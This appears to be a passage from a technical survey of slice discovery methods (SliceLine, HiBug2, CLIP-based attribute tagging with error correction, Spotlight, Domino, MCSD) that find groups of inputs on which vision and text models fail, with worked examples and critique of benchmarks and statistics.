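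The earlier vehicle detector was wrong on 50% of the 40 snow photographs and 5% of all 1,000 photographs. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, the snow slice scores 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 24 = 7.35. A group of ten photographs with eight errors would score 9.3, so the size penalty alone does not keep tiny groups off the list. SliceLine also requires a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 records, whichever is larger.

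No slice can score above zero when α is 0.5, the value at which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts as balanced. The formula then reduces to ½ × (n / |S|) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), and that share cannot exceed 1. Users therefore need an α above 0.5 to get positive scores.

Even with α at 0.95, SliceLine's score can rank slices differently from Slice Finder. In the census table, people with doctorates have the largest effect size, but applying SliceLine's formula to the same figures gives them a score of −3.1, because they make up only one record in 75. Men score 0.14 and are the only slice in the table above zero. An engineer who cares about small groups would have to raise α further.

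SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without examining every combination. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove records from its slice, so neither the slice's size nor its total number of errors can grow. The average error can go up or down, but the limits on size and total errors still bound the score.

Suppose the detector made 12 errors on 100 photographs taken at night. There are 40 snow photographs, so a slice of snowy night photographs can have at most 40 members and at most 12 errors. The minimum slice size is 32, so the slice's best possible score is 4.66, from 12 errors in 32 photographs. The snow slice has already scored 7.35, so if the user wants only the top slice, SliceLine can skip snow-at-night and every longer rule that includes it without checking any photographs. SliceLine also skips any slice whose best possible score is zero or below, or whose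 greatest possible size is under the minimum.

This makes complete searches fast. On the census data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search all rules with up to three conditions, whereas Slice Finder's developers had reported more than 100 seconds for their search on a single worker. On a dataset from the advertising company Criteo with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million attribute values were common enough to form a slice, and a cluster of computers searched rules with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. Where many columns carried the same information, the search could skip few combinations, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the rules to three or four conditions.

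SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that the minimum slice size, the short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. Their argument is reasonable for large datasets, where 1% of the data is thousands of records, but not for small ones. With a true error rate of 5%, a slice of 32 records has a 0.5% chance of containing six or more errors, nearly four times the expected number. A search through 10,000 such slices would find about 50 with that many errors by chance, and the short list shows the worst slices first.

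### Giving photographs columns

A vision-language model such as CLIP can supply the attribute columns that photographs lack, because it places images and phrases in the same embedding space. To determine whether a portrait shows a hat, a program compares the image with phrases for "wearing a hat" and "not wearing a hat" and picks the closer one. Repeating this for every attribute turns each image into a row in a table, which can then be searched in the same way.

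Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call this order "tag-then-slice" in *HiBug2*. Domino, by contrast, forms a cluster first and then looks for a description. HiBug2 also has a model choose the attributes. It shows pairs of images to OpenAI's GPT-4 and prompts it for attributes on which they differ and for anything that could make the task difficult, such as features that blur the line between two similar categories. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including lighting and sharpness. GPT-4 then tags every image, which takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests.

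The search resembles SliceLine's, but it skips rules only by size, dropping any slice with fewer than ten images. It then removes slices on which the model does better than on a slice with one fewer condition, since the extra condition doesn't help explain the errors. An error slice is any remaining slice on which performance is at least 0.2 below the overall level.

By this definition, models have many error slices. Chen and colleagues tested three classifiers on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, using rules with three attributes. They counted 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small image network, and 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, both vision-language models. Some of the slices are easy to understand. ResNet18 mistook white teddy bears that held nothing for polar bears, and BLIP tended to call black bears sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo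 fence. Others are probably due to chance. ResNet18 was right on 78% of a held-out test set, so a random group of ten images would fall below the threshold about 5% of the time, and HiBug2 doesn't correct for the number of slices it examines.

The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average across four detectors of cars and pedestrians, which suggests that those images are hard for any detector. The overlap was only 31% across the three bear classifiers, so their failures probably depended more on what each model had learned.

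### Repairing one slice changes others

To test whether the 1,086 slices were separate problems, Chen and colleagues repaired one slice and measured what happened to the others. They chose white, sitting teddy bears, of which ResNet18 recognised only half, and trained the network for 20 more passes on 20 matching images from data they had set aside.

| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
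|---|---|---|
| In the repaired slice | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| In error slices that overlap it | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| In error slices that do not overlap it | 0.829 | 0.791 |

Accuracy also rose slightly in the overlapping slices, which share either the white colour or the sitting pose. Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs. Several slices may share one fault, an underlying cause of many failures, so the number of slices is a poor guide to the number of faults.

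The evidence comes from a single slice and one small set of images. An image can belong to several slices at once, so some of the 2.2-point gain in the overlapping slices may come from images they share with the repaired slice. The 3.8-point fall elsewhere is larger than that gain, and the researchers attribute the fall to overfitting on the 20 images. An engineer who repaired slices one at a time would therefore have to retest all the others after each repair.

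### Attributes from the operational design domain

HiBug2 lets a language model decide which attributes matter. For a safety-relevant system, experts may already have listed them in an operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. For an automated car, the ODD can include the kinds of pedestrian the car must recognise as well as roads and weather. If the slices are defined by these conditions, a safety case can refer to the same conditions as the test results. This approach also fits newer standards such as ISO/PAS 8800.

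In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) took their attributes from a published description of pedestrians for automotive operational design domains. The attributes were gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, size and, where the data allowed, occlusion and whether the person was a construction worker. They cut each pedestrian out of the image so that CLIP would see only that person, and had CLIP choose a tag for each attribute except occlusion and size, which came from the datasets' annotations. They put the attributes in a table with a column recording whether the model under test had failed on each pedestrian, then ran SliceLine on the table.

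They modified SliceLine by leaving out its pruning, because the list of attributes was short enough to check every rule with one or two conditions. They also corrected the error rates to account for wrong tags.

Wrong tags tend to hide a weakness. If many of the pedestrians tagged "young" are really adults, the error rate of the tagged group will be close to that of adults, even if the detector does badly on children. The correction estimates what the error rate would be with perfect tags:

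true error rate = [e₁ × q₀ − e₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

e₁ is the error rate among people with the tag and e₀ the rate among people without it. q₁ is the share of tagged people who really have the attribute, and q₀ the share of untagged people who really lack it. Suppose 60% of the people tagged "young" are young and 95% of those tagged "adult" are adults. The detector misses 20% of the first group and 8% of the second. The formula gives a true miss rate of 28.7% for young people, and the matching formula for adults gives 6.9%. The gap grows from 12 points to nearly 22.

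In general, the correction divides the observed gap by q₁ + q₀ − 1. If that number is close to zero, the tags carry almost no information, and Gannamaneni and colleagues discard the slice. They estimate q₁ and q₀ by checking 60 images by hand for each tag. The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's, but a dark, distant figure could easily confuse both. The full equation has extra terms to account for such shared mistakes, but the researchers leave them out because they require too much manual labelling.

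### How well the correction works

The researchers first tested the method on an artificial table of 200,000 rows with nine two-valued attributes. Of the 162 possible rules with one or two conditions, about 30 were weak slices. They generated tags of good, medium and bad quality and repeated the test 100 times for each. With good tags, the search found nearly the same slices with or without the correction. With worse tags, the uncorrected search missed many weak slices. Merging the results of the corrected and uncorrected searches recovered most of the weak slices, along with some false ones.

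They then turned to the CelebA portraits, whose human-made labels allow a check on CLIP's tags. They tested whether a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a large general image collection, could recognise that each portrait showed a person. It succeeded on 94.4% of the 202,599 portraits. The table gives its error rate on four of the seven slices at the top of the merged list.

| Slice | With CLIP's tags | After correction | With human labels |
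|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

All seven slices involve hats, probably because the model treats the hat as the main object and answers "artifact". The list included the six worst slices according to the human labels. The uncorrected search ranked "hat and pale skin" first, but CLIP is poor at judging pale skin, and the correction discarded that slice as unreliable. The corrected error rate was too high in six of the seven slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. That holds if engineers can investigate every warning, but the corrected rates shouldn't be used as measurements.

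The seven slices about hats also resemble the slices for husbands and wives in the census data. The second condition in each rule may add little, and an engineer would probably treat the whole list as one problem.

### Weaknesses in driving and railway models

The researchers applied the method mainly to three models that detect or outline pedestrians. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects, and they tested it on BDD100k, a collection of American road scenes. SETR assigns a category to every pixel, and they tested it on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets. An industrial partner had trained the third model, Panoptic-FCN, for railway scenes, and they tested it on RailSem19. They scored each pedestrian by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. They left out very small pedestrians because neither CLIP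 nor a person could tag them reliably and because size would otherwise dominate the results.

The table shows the largest and the worst of the top five slices for each model, with the share of pedestrians in each slice and its corrected error rate. The overall rates follow from the reported gaps.

| Model and data | Overall error | Largest slice | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Not blurry (34.4%): 12.6% | Not blurry, occluded (14.2%): 22.1% |
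| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin (13.3%): 5.9% | Adult, dark skin (9.2%): 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young (25.5%): 86.6% | Young, dark skin (8.1%): 100% |

All five top slices for SETR involve dark skin. Four of the top five for Panoptic-FCN involve young people, and the fifth combines dark skin with dark clothing. These would be serious findings for a safety engineer, but their size depends heavily on the correction for CLIP's tagging errors. In the researchers' sample of 60 from Cityscapes, only 55% of the people CLIP tagged as dark-skinned had dark skin. The tag "white" was right 95% of the time. With these two accuracy rates, the correction doubles the observed gap.

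The road-scene result is weaker. The top five slices for Faster R-CNN all contain "not blurry", which is an odd weakness for a detector. On this dataset, CLIP's "not blurry" tag was right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" tag 71% of the time. The correction therefore divides the observed gap by 0.19, making it more than five times larger. Both percentages are uncertain by about six points, so the true multiplier could be much smaller or larger. Poor tags could have produced much of this apparent weakness.

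The 100% error rate on the railway data is also suspect. The overall rate is 64.4% and the reported gap is 46 points, which add up to 110%. The correction apparently produced this impossible value, and the final table caps it at 100%. When a rule contains two uncertain tags, the correction applies the multipliers for both.

*GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a different safeguard for systems in which a language model writes free-form descriptions of possible failures. It notes that a high error rate in a subgroup may come from noisy grouping or hallucinated matches, and that the Bayesian correction needs a fixed set of tags. It therefore scores how closely each object matches a description and tests whether errors become more frequent as the match gets closer. A few mislabelled objects are less likely to produce such a trend, although the test still depends on the quality of the scores.

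### Checking whether the attribute is the cause

Even with perfect tags, a slice may have a high error rate for reasons unrelated to its name. If the children in a dataset mostly stand far from the camera, the errors in a slice called "young" may be due to distance, in which case collecting more pictures of children close to the camera would not help.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, had already developed a check for this. They trained a network, DeepLabv3+, to outline people in images from CARLA, a driving simulator that records the exact properties of every pedestrian. CARLA's pedestrians come from a set of numbered 3D figures, and the network did worse on some than on others. The researchers wanted to know whether the figures themselves were the reason.

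They compared two figures at a time. For each pedestrian in the smaller group, they found the most similar pedestrian in the larger one, based on distance, visibility, number of pixels, size and horizontal position in the image. They dropped pairs that were not similar enough and averaged the difference in IoU over the rest. If the gap disappears among matched pairs, the figure is probably not the cause of the gap.

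| Weak figure | Average IoU gap to four strong figures | Gap between matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 9 | 0.156 to 0.183 | −0.027 to 0.051 |
| Figure 23 | 0.176 to 0.203 | 0.221 to 0.240 |

After matching, the gap for figure 9 almost vanished, because the strong figures did almost as badly in similar situations. Figure 26 was the best, but its pedestrians that matched figure 9's had an average IoU of only 0.377, compared with 0.616 for the others. Generating more images of figure 9 would therefore have been a poor use of effort. For figure 23, the gap grew slightly. It had about half as many training examples as figure 26, so more data might help.

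The check can only rule out the attributes it matches on. If figure 23 wears an unusual coat and nobody recorded clothing, the coat could still be a cause. The analysis also excluded pedestrians the network missed completely, which are the failures that matter most on a road. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not apply the check to the skin-colour and age slices in 2025, so those attributes may not be what causes the failures. They mention the check as a way to examine causes in future work.

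### What a list of attributes leaves out

Rules made of named attributes are easy to act on, because an engineer who reads "hat, female" knows which photographs to collect. Unlike Domino's membership rules, they also apply to unlabeled inputs, although someone must still locate each pedestrian before CLIP can tag it. A rule can even describe a combination with no recorded failures. HiBug2 replaces one tag in a known error slice with a similar one and predicts that the model will do poorly on the new slice too. On these predicted slices, performance was 7.6% below the overall level in bear classification and 64.6% below it in object detection.

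However, the search cannot find a weakness related to an attribute that is not on the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no ODD is complete. They also searched only for missed pedestrians, because studying false alarms would require attributes for everything a detector could mistake for a person.

Their comparison on CelebA suggests how much a list can miss. They also ran Domino and Spotlight, the second of which searches the tested network's own embedding for regions of high loss. Spotlight's top slice contained 4,050 portraits with an error rate of 92%, compared with 69% for the worst named slice. The researchers measured its overlap with the five worst named slices by the Jaccard index, the number of images two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them. The values were only about 0.3, which they took to mean that Spotlight and the other methods might be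 finding weaknesses outside the list.

But the index is low partly because the groups differ in size. The largest of the five named slices, people with hats who aren't bald, has 9,795 members. An index of 0.31 means that about 3,300 of Spotlight's 4,050 images belong to it. So Spotlight also found mostly people with hats, in particular those the model misclassified. Some unlisted property, such as the type of hat, may distinguish these images from the rest of the slice. Or, since Spotlight searches directly for high loss, it may have collected mistakes that have nothing else in common.

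The two approaches can therefore work together. A person could look through Spotlight's images, guess what distinguishes them, and add that attribute to the list. The rule search would then show whether the guess holds across the whole dataset. Much the same happened with chest drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern, and it became a label that anyone could use to measure the slice.

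## Spotlight and Domino: searching an embedding for dense failure

Spotlight and Domino, two methods from 2022, search an embedding for regions where a model's mistakes lie close together. They don't need a list of attributes. The user works out afterwards what the inputs in each region have in common.

### How Spotlight finds a region

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, use the tested network's last hidden layer as the embedding. For each labelled input i, they record the values xᵢ in that layer and the network's loss ℓᵢ. A spotlight is a ball in this space with a centre μ and a precision τ, and it gives each input a weight:

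kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The function is a kernel, which means it turns a distance into a weight. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ, so a higher precision τ gives a smaller ball.

Spotlight moves and resizes the ball to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

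The minimum total weight S stops the ball from shrinking onto a single mistake. Suppose three images lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, with losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and the ball is centred at 0.

| Precision τ | Radius | Weights | Total weight | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 0.0625 | 4 | 1, 0.94, 0.75 | 2.69 | 1.19 |

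With no minimum weight, Spotlight picks the smallest ball, which contains only the worst mistake. If the minimum weight S is 1.5, that ball falls below it, so Spotlight picks the ball with a radius of 2, which has the higher loss of the remaining two.

The search begins with a ball wide enough to cover the whole dataset and adjusts μ and τ over 5,000 small steps. A penalty keeps the ball wide at first and lets it contract gradually towards the minimum weight. When d'Eon and colleagues instead penalised only balls below the minimum weight, the search often got stuck on a poor solution.

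To look for a second region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the inputs it has already covered and runs the same search again:

ℓᵢ′ = (1 − kᵢ / max k) ℓᵢ

After the search with a radius of 2, the loss of the image at the centre would fall from 2.0 to 0, and that of the next image from 1.2 to 0.3. The third image had no weight, so its loss would stay at 0.1. The researchers repeated this to get three to five regions for each model. Users have to decide when new regions no longer have a high enough loss or a recognisable theme.

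They also have to choose S. On one set of face photographs, the average loss was 1.51 in a spotlight covering 0.1% of the data, 0.70 at 2% and 0.56 at 10%. The smallest group was hard to describe, and the largest was too broad to isolate the high-loss images. The researchers settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

### What Spotlight found

The face photographs came from FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 images roughly balanced across seven racial groups and two genders. d’Eon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict the gender label. The five spotlights on this network contained profile views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight had no access to the age or race labels. The photographs with the highest individual losses had no clear theme.

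Spotlight also works on text because it needs only losses and hidden-layer values. The researchers ran it on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a sentiment classifier that a language-model developer trained on English. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently classified as negative. Sorting reviews by loss would not have revealed this failure, because the highest-loss reviews were almost all mislabelled, such as a scathing review with a rating of four or five stars.

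The results on 6,000 chest X-rays were weaker. Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to spot among the worst individual mistakes. The researchers lacked the radiological knowledge to say whether the images in each of the other groups had anything in common.

They also tested Spotlight on a failing group that they had planted themselves. They took 3,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, each with six subclasses of 50 images. They gave random labels to every image in one subclass, so that the network's answers on it would count as mostly wrong. In 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was usually around 0.7. For example, a method would score 0.7 if it returned 50 images and 35 of them belonged to the planted group.

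An ordinary Gaussian mixture sometimes did as well but often did much worse. GEORGE, the method that clusters each class separately, scored lower still, because the random labels had scattered the planted group across classes. However, the test suits Spotlight because the researchers did not retrain the network after changing the labels, so the images in the subclass still had similar hidden-layer values. In a real failure, the network may never have learned to separate the failing group from other images.

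The loss alone may not distinguish a missed vehicle from a false alarm, so one spotlight may contain both kinds of mistake even if they have different causes.

### Domino's three steps

Domino keeps the two kinds of mistake apart by using the correct label and the model's prediction as separate pieces of information. Its procedure has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network trained on pairs of inputs and text turns each input into a list of numbers. For ordinary photographs, this is CLIP. For X-rays and for EEG recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on scans or recordings paired with doctors' reports.
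2. **Slice.** The error-aware mixture groups the inputs.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The subtraction removes what all cars have in common, for example, so that a slice of unusual cars does not simply get the description "car".

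The phrases come from a list that the user prepares, and Domino cannot produce a description that is not on it. For ImageNet, the researchers inserted each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into "a photo of …". For CelebA, a language model filled in the blanks in 30 templates about people. For medical data, the researchers used sentences from doctors' reports.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues test the method on a standard ResNet-18 that distinguishes cars from other objects. The network has an AUROC of 0.998 and makes 155 mistakes on 50,000 images. One of Domino's slices contains 15 images, mostly cars the network missed, and the descriptions suggest the photographs were taken from inside a car. Other slices show racing cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, and one has no visible theme. Whether a slice matters depends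 on the application. Stanford AI Lab points out that the self-driving car company Waymo may not care about car interiors, whereas a sports broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars.

### The mixture and its exponent

The slicing step fits a mixture model by maximising this log-likelihood:

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the inputs i and the inner sum over the slices j. P(Sⱼ) is the prior, the share of all inputs that belong to slice j. The other three terms give the probability, within that slice, of the input's embedding zᵢ, its correct label yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ. The embedding term is a Gaussian density, as in an ordinary Gaussian mixture. The label and prediction terms are frequencies. For example, the model might predict "no vehicle" for 90% of the inputs in a slice. Multiplying the three terms assumes that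 the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a slice.

The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. An input's weight in a slice is that slice's product divided by the total over all slices. Suppose there are two slices with priors of 0.8 and 0.2, and that an image's embedding and label are equally probable in both. The model answered "no vehicle", an answer with a probability of 0.1 in the first slice and 0.9 in the second. The equal terms cancel, which leaves

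weight in the second slice = 0.2 × 0.9^γ / (0.8 × 0.1^γ + 0.2 × 0.9^γ)

| γ | Weight in the second slice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 10 | more than 0.99999 |

At γ = 0, the prediction has no effect and the weight equals the prior. At γ = 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the weight is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. This looks extreme in the example only because the embedding terms cancel there. Domino typically compresses an embedding to 128 numbers, and small differences across that many numbers add up. If each number were about 2% more probable in the first slice, the embedding would outweigh the prediction at γ = 1. At γ = 10, each number would have to be about 19% more probable to do so. The researchers had found that adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often failed, probably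 because the other numbers outweighed it.

A high γ produces slices with many errors that may have no common theme, and a low γ produces coherent slices on which the model may do well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to adjust γ by looking at the results. In their walkthrough, they used 40 for the car detector and 20 for portraits, so 10 is not a safe default. An input can also change slices when the model changes, because the formula includes the model's prediction. For example, if a new version corrects a mistake on an image, that image may leave the error slice.

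The mixture describes all the data, including regions where the model does well. Domino therefore fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gap between the average label and the average prediction. If 90% of a slice's images contain a vehicle and the model reports one in 10%, the gap is large. A slice with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would have no gap, however many mistakes it contained. To make such mixed slices less likely, Domino starts the fitting from groups whose members nearly all have the same label and the same prediction.

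### A benchmark of 1,235 planted failures

Looking at a few slices by eye cannot show how often a method misses one. To measure this, Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately trained models to fail on known groups. Each setting in their 2022 benchmark consists of a dataset, a model and one or more ground-truth slices. They kept a setting only if the model's accuracy was lower on the slice by their ten-point threshold. They built three types of slice, based on a survey of failures in published work:

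| Type | How the researchers created it | Range | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Made one subclass a small share of its class in the training data | 1% to 10% of the class | 202 |
| Correlation | Selected training data so that the label was correlated with another attribute | correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy label | Gave some members of one subclass wrong labels | 1% to 30% of the subclass | 327 |

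Of the 1,235 settings, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use EEG recordings.

In one correlation setting, a model must detect neckties in CelebA portraits. The researchers selected 30,000 portraits in which wearing a tie and wearing glasses had a correlation of 0.8. If half the people in a set of 1,000 wear ties and half wear glasses, a correlation of 0.8 means 450 wear both, 450 wear neither, 50 wear only a tie, and 50 wear only glasses. A model that looked only for glasses would be right 90% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, the same shortcut would be right 60% of the time, so a model would be less likely to learn it.

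The trained model correctly identified 99.1% of the people without ties, but only about half of those who also wore glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, almost all of people with glasses and no tie. Its ten most typical members all belonged to the ground-truth slice.

A trained model may also fail on groups that nobody planted. If a method finds one of these and misses the planted slice, the benchmark counts that as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added 1,603 settings that used simulated models with randomly drawn predictions. A simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the planted slice. Outside it, the model was right 75% of the time on photographs and 80% on medical data. The errors outside the slice were random, so they were unlikely to form another coherent group. Simulated models are easier to interpret but less realistic, and methods often scored higher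 on them than on trained ones.

The score in both cases is precision-at-10. The researchers compare the top ten images in every discovered slice with the ground-truth slice and keep the best match, which raises the score somewhat. If a tenth of the test images belonged to the ground-truth slice and a method returned five slices of random images, the best of the five would have an average precision-at-10 of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for a single random slice.

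Most later studies have kept this measure even though it ignores recall. According to *GH-ESD*, recall depends too much on the criteria for matching discovered slices to true ones.

### What Domino recovered

Domino recovered only 36% of the slices across the 1,235 trained settings, but this was clearly better than earlier methods. Their figure is no more than 23% in the paper's introduction, while the 12-point lead given in the abstract implies 24%. All the methods generally did worse on rare slices than on the other two types, and weak planted effects were particularly hard to find.

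To test the slicing step separately, the researchers ran every method on CLIP-style embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE.

d’Eon and colleagues object to the comparison with Spotlight. They write that the reported performance does not match their own experience and suspect that the learning rate was too low. The set-ups did differ. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the default settings of the published code, with 1,000 steps per spotlight instead of the 5,000 that Spotlight's developers used in their own paper. They also ran it on CLIP-style embeddings, although Spotlight's developers had designed it for the tested network's last hidden layer. Later tests disagree on which method is better: *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports higher precision-at-10 for Domino on all four of its datasets,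 while Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, report that Spotlight found 79% of the planted failures in a set of synthetic images and Domino 64%.

Domino described slices about as well as it found them. A description counted as correct if the top phrase contained the planted slice's name or a synonym. This test covered only photographs.

| Type of slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
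|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The abstract gives an overall figure of 35%, which is close to the lowest of the three rates. These are good results for an automatic tool that has to pick the right name from thousands of phrases, but an engineer who read only the top phrase would get the wrong name more than half the time.

### Where simpler choices did as well

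Two results in the same paper weaken the case for Domino's more elaborate parts. In one, a baseline that uses no embedding beat Domino's mixture on correlation slices in photographs. The baseline sorts the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, a table of correct labels against predictions, and returns each cell as a slice. For a detector with two answers, the cells are hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

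In the necktie example, if a model relies only on glasses, every false alarm is a person with glasses and no tie, and every miss is a person with a tie and no glasses, so the two cells of mistakes match the planted groups exactly. Clustering the embeddings can only split these cells or mix them with other images. Correlation slices make up 57% of the benchmark, so a method's overall score depends heavily on a type of failure that a simple table of mistakes can often reveal.

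The table still can't replace slice discovery. It puts all false alarms in one cell, whatever their causes, and doesn't show that glasses are involved. If the model had several faults, the table would mix together the mistakes they cause.

On photographs with simulated models, CLIP embeddings had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570, nine points higher than embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images without text. With trained models, there was no difference between the two. Stanford AI Lab summarises the advantage of embeddings trained with text as at least nine points, but doesn't mention that it disappeared on photographs with trained models.

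Both CLIP and BiT beat the tested classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points on trained models. This supports using a separate network, whether or not it was trained with text. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, since a classifier that relies on glasses has to represent them. The pattern was the same on X-rays, where the classifier's own activations did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices. Domino still needs an embedding trained with text to describe the slices, because that step requires images and phrases in the same space.

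### Measuring coherence without annotations

Under the 2022 benchmark, a method scores only by finding annotated slices, so a coherent group of failures with no label counts as a miss. In 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed manifold compactness, a measure of coherence that needs no annotations. It is the average number of nearest-neighbour links per member that stay inside the slice.

The name comes from the idea that images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger embedding space. Two points on such a surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like the tips of a horseshoe. Links between near neighbours follow the surface, whereas variance measures straight-line distances.

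Their search algorithm, MCSD, gives every image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, n is the number of images, and α is the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The weight λ sets how much a link counts relative to a unit of loss. Suppose the slice can hold three images. Three unconnected images with losses of 1 each score 3, while three images with losses of 1, 1 and 0 and four links between them score 2 + 4λ, which is higher if λ is above 0.25. MCSD may therefore include images that the model classified correctly if they have enough links to the rest of the slice.

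Unlike Spotlight, MCSD does not require the region to be a ball. It finds one slice at a time, and the user can remove that slice and search again. It then trains a small classifier to recognise members of the slice in new data from their embeddings.

The evaluation of MCSD used the 886 publicly available settings of the 2022 benchmark, all of which consist of photographs. PlaneSpot, a third method in the comparison, clusters a two-dimensional version of the embedding together with the model's confidence.

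| Method | Precision-at-10: correlation | Precision-at-10: rare | Precision-at-10: noisy label | Compactness: correlation | Compactness: rare | Compactness: noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 | 4.78 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.53 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 | 2.93 | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 6.22 | 7.81 | 8.71 |

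MCSD's high compactness is expected because the algorithm maximises it. Its lead in precision is better evidence that it works well, because the search never uses the slice annotations. The four methods rank in the same order on compactness and precision, except that Spotlight's correlation slices are more compact than Domino's but less precise. This agreement supports using compactness in place of annotations, though four methods are a small sample.

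Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. The model did better on some of the supposed error slices than it did overall. A method shouldn't be expected to find those slices, so they scored each setting on the slice where the model did worst. Anyone who scores a method on every annotated slice in the public version will wrongly penalize it for missing some slices that are not real error slices.

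The researchers then ran MCSD on models with no planted failures. A classifier for blond hair in CelebA was right on 76.4% of blond people but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice, and every image they sampled from the slice showed a man. GEORGE's clusters had mixed these same blond men with many women. Spotlight found a group with lower accuracy, 26.3%, but its compactness was 5.71, compared with 8.09 for MCSD. Among people who were not blond, MCSD returned portraits of women in a vintage style. CelebA has no label for vintage portraits, so a benchmark based on its annotations could not have counted this slice as a success.

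MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it also works on object detectors, whereas Domino was designed for classifiers. On the road scenes of BDD100K, the detector's average precision, a standard score that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall but 53.8% in MCSD's slice. For traffic lights, it was 69.2% overall and 57.3% in the slice. The sampled images in both slices were all taken at night. Gannamaneni and colleagues had searched the same dataset for weaknesses in pedestrian detection, but their list of attributes did not include time of day.

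On CheXpert, the slice of ill patients consisted of frontal X-rays, and the slice of healthy patients consisted of side views. The researchers also tested whether knowing the slice helped repair the model. They moved matching X-rays from the validation data into the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on its worst annotated group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% when they added the same number of X-rays at random. In the same test on CelebA, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% for random additions.

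## Planted failures: measuring what the methods miss

The vintage portraits that MCSD found in CelebA would count as a false alarm in any benchmark built on CelebA's annotations. To tell a false alarm from a real discovery, a tester has to know every error slice the model has. A tester also can't calculate recall across slices, the share of the model's error slices that a method finds, without knowing how many there are.

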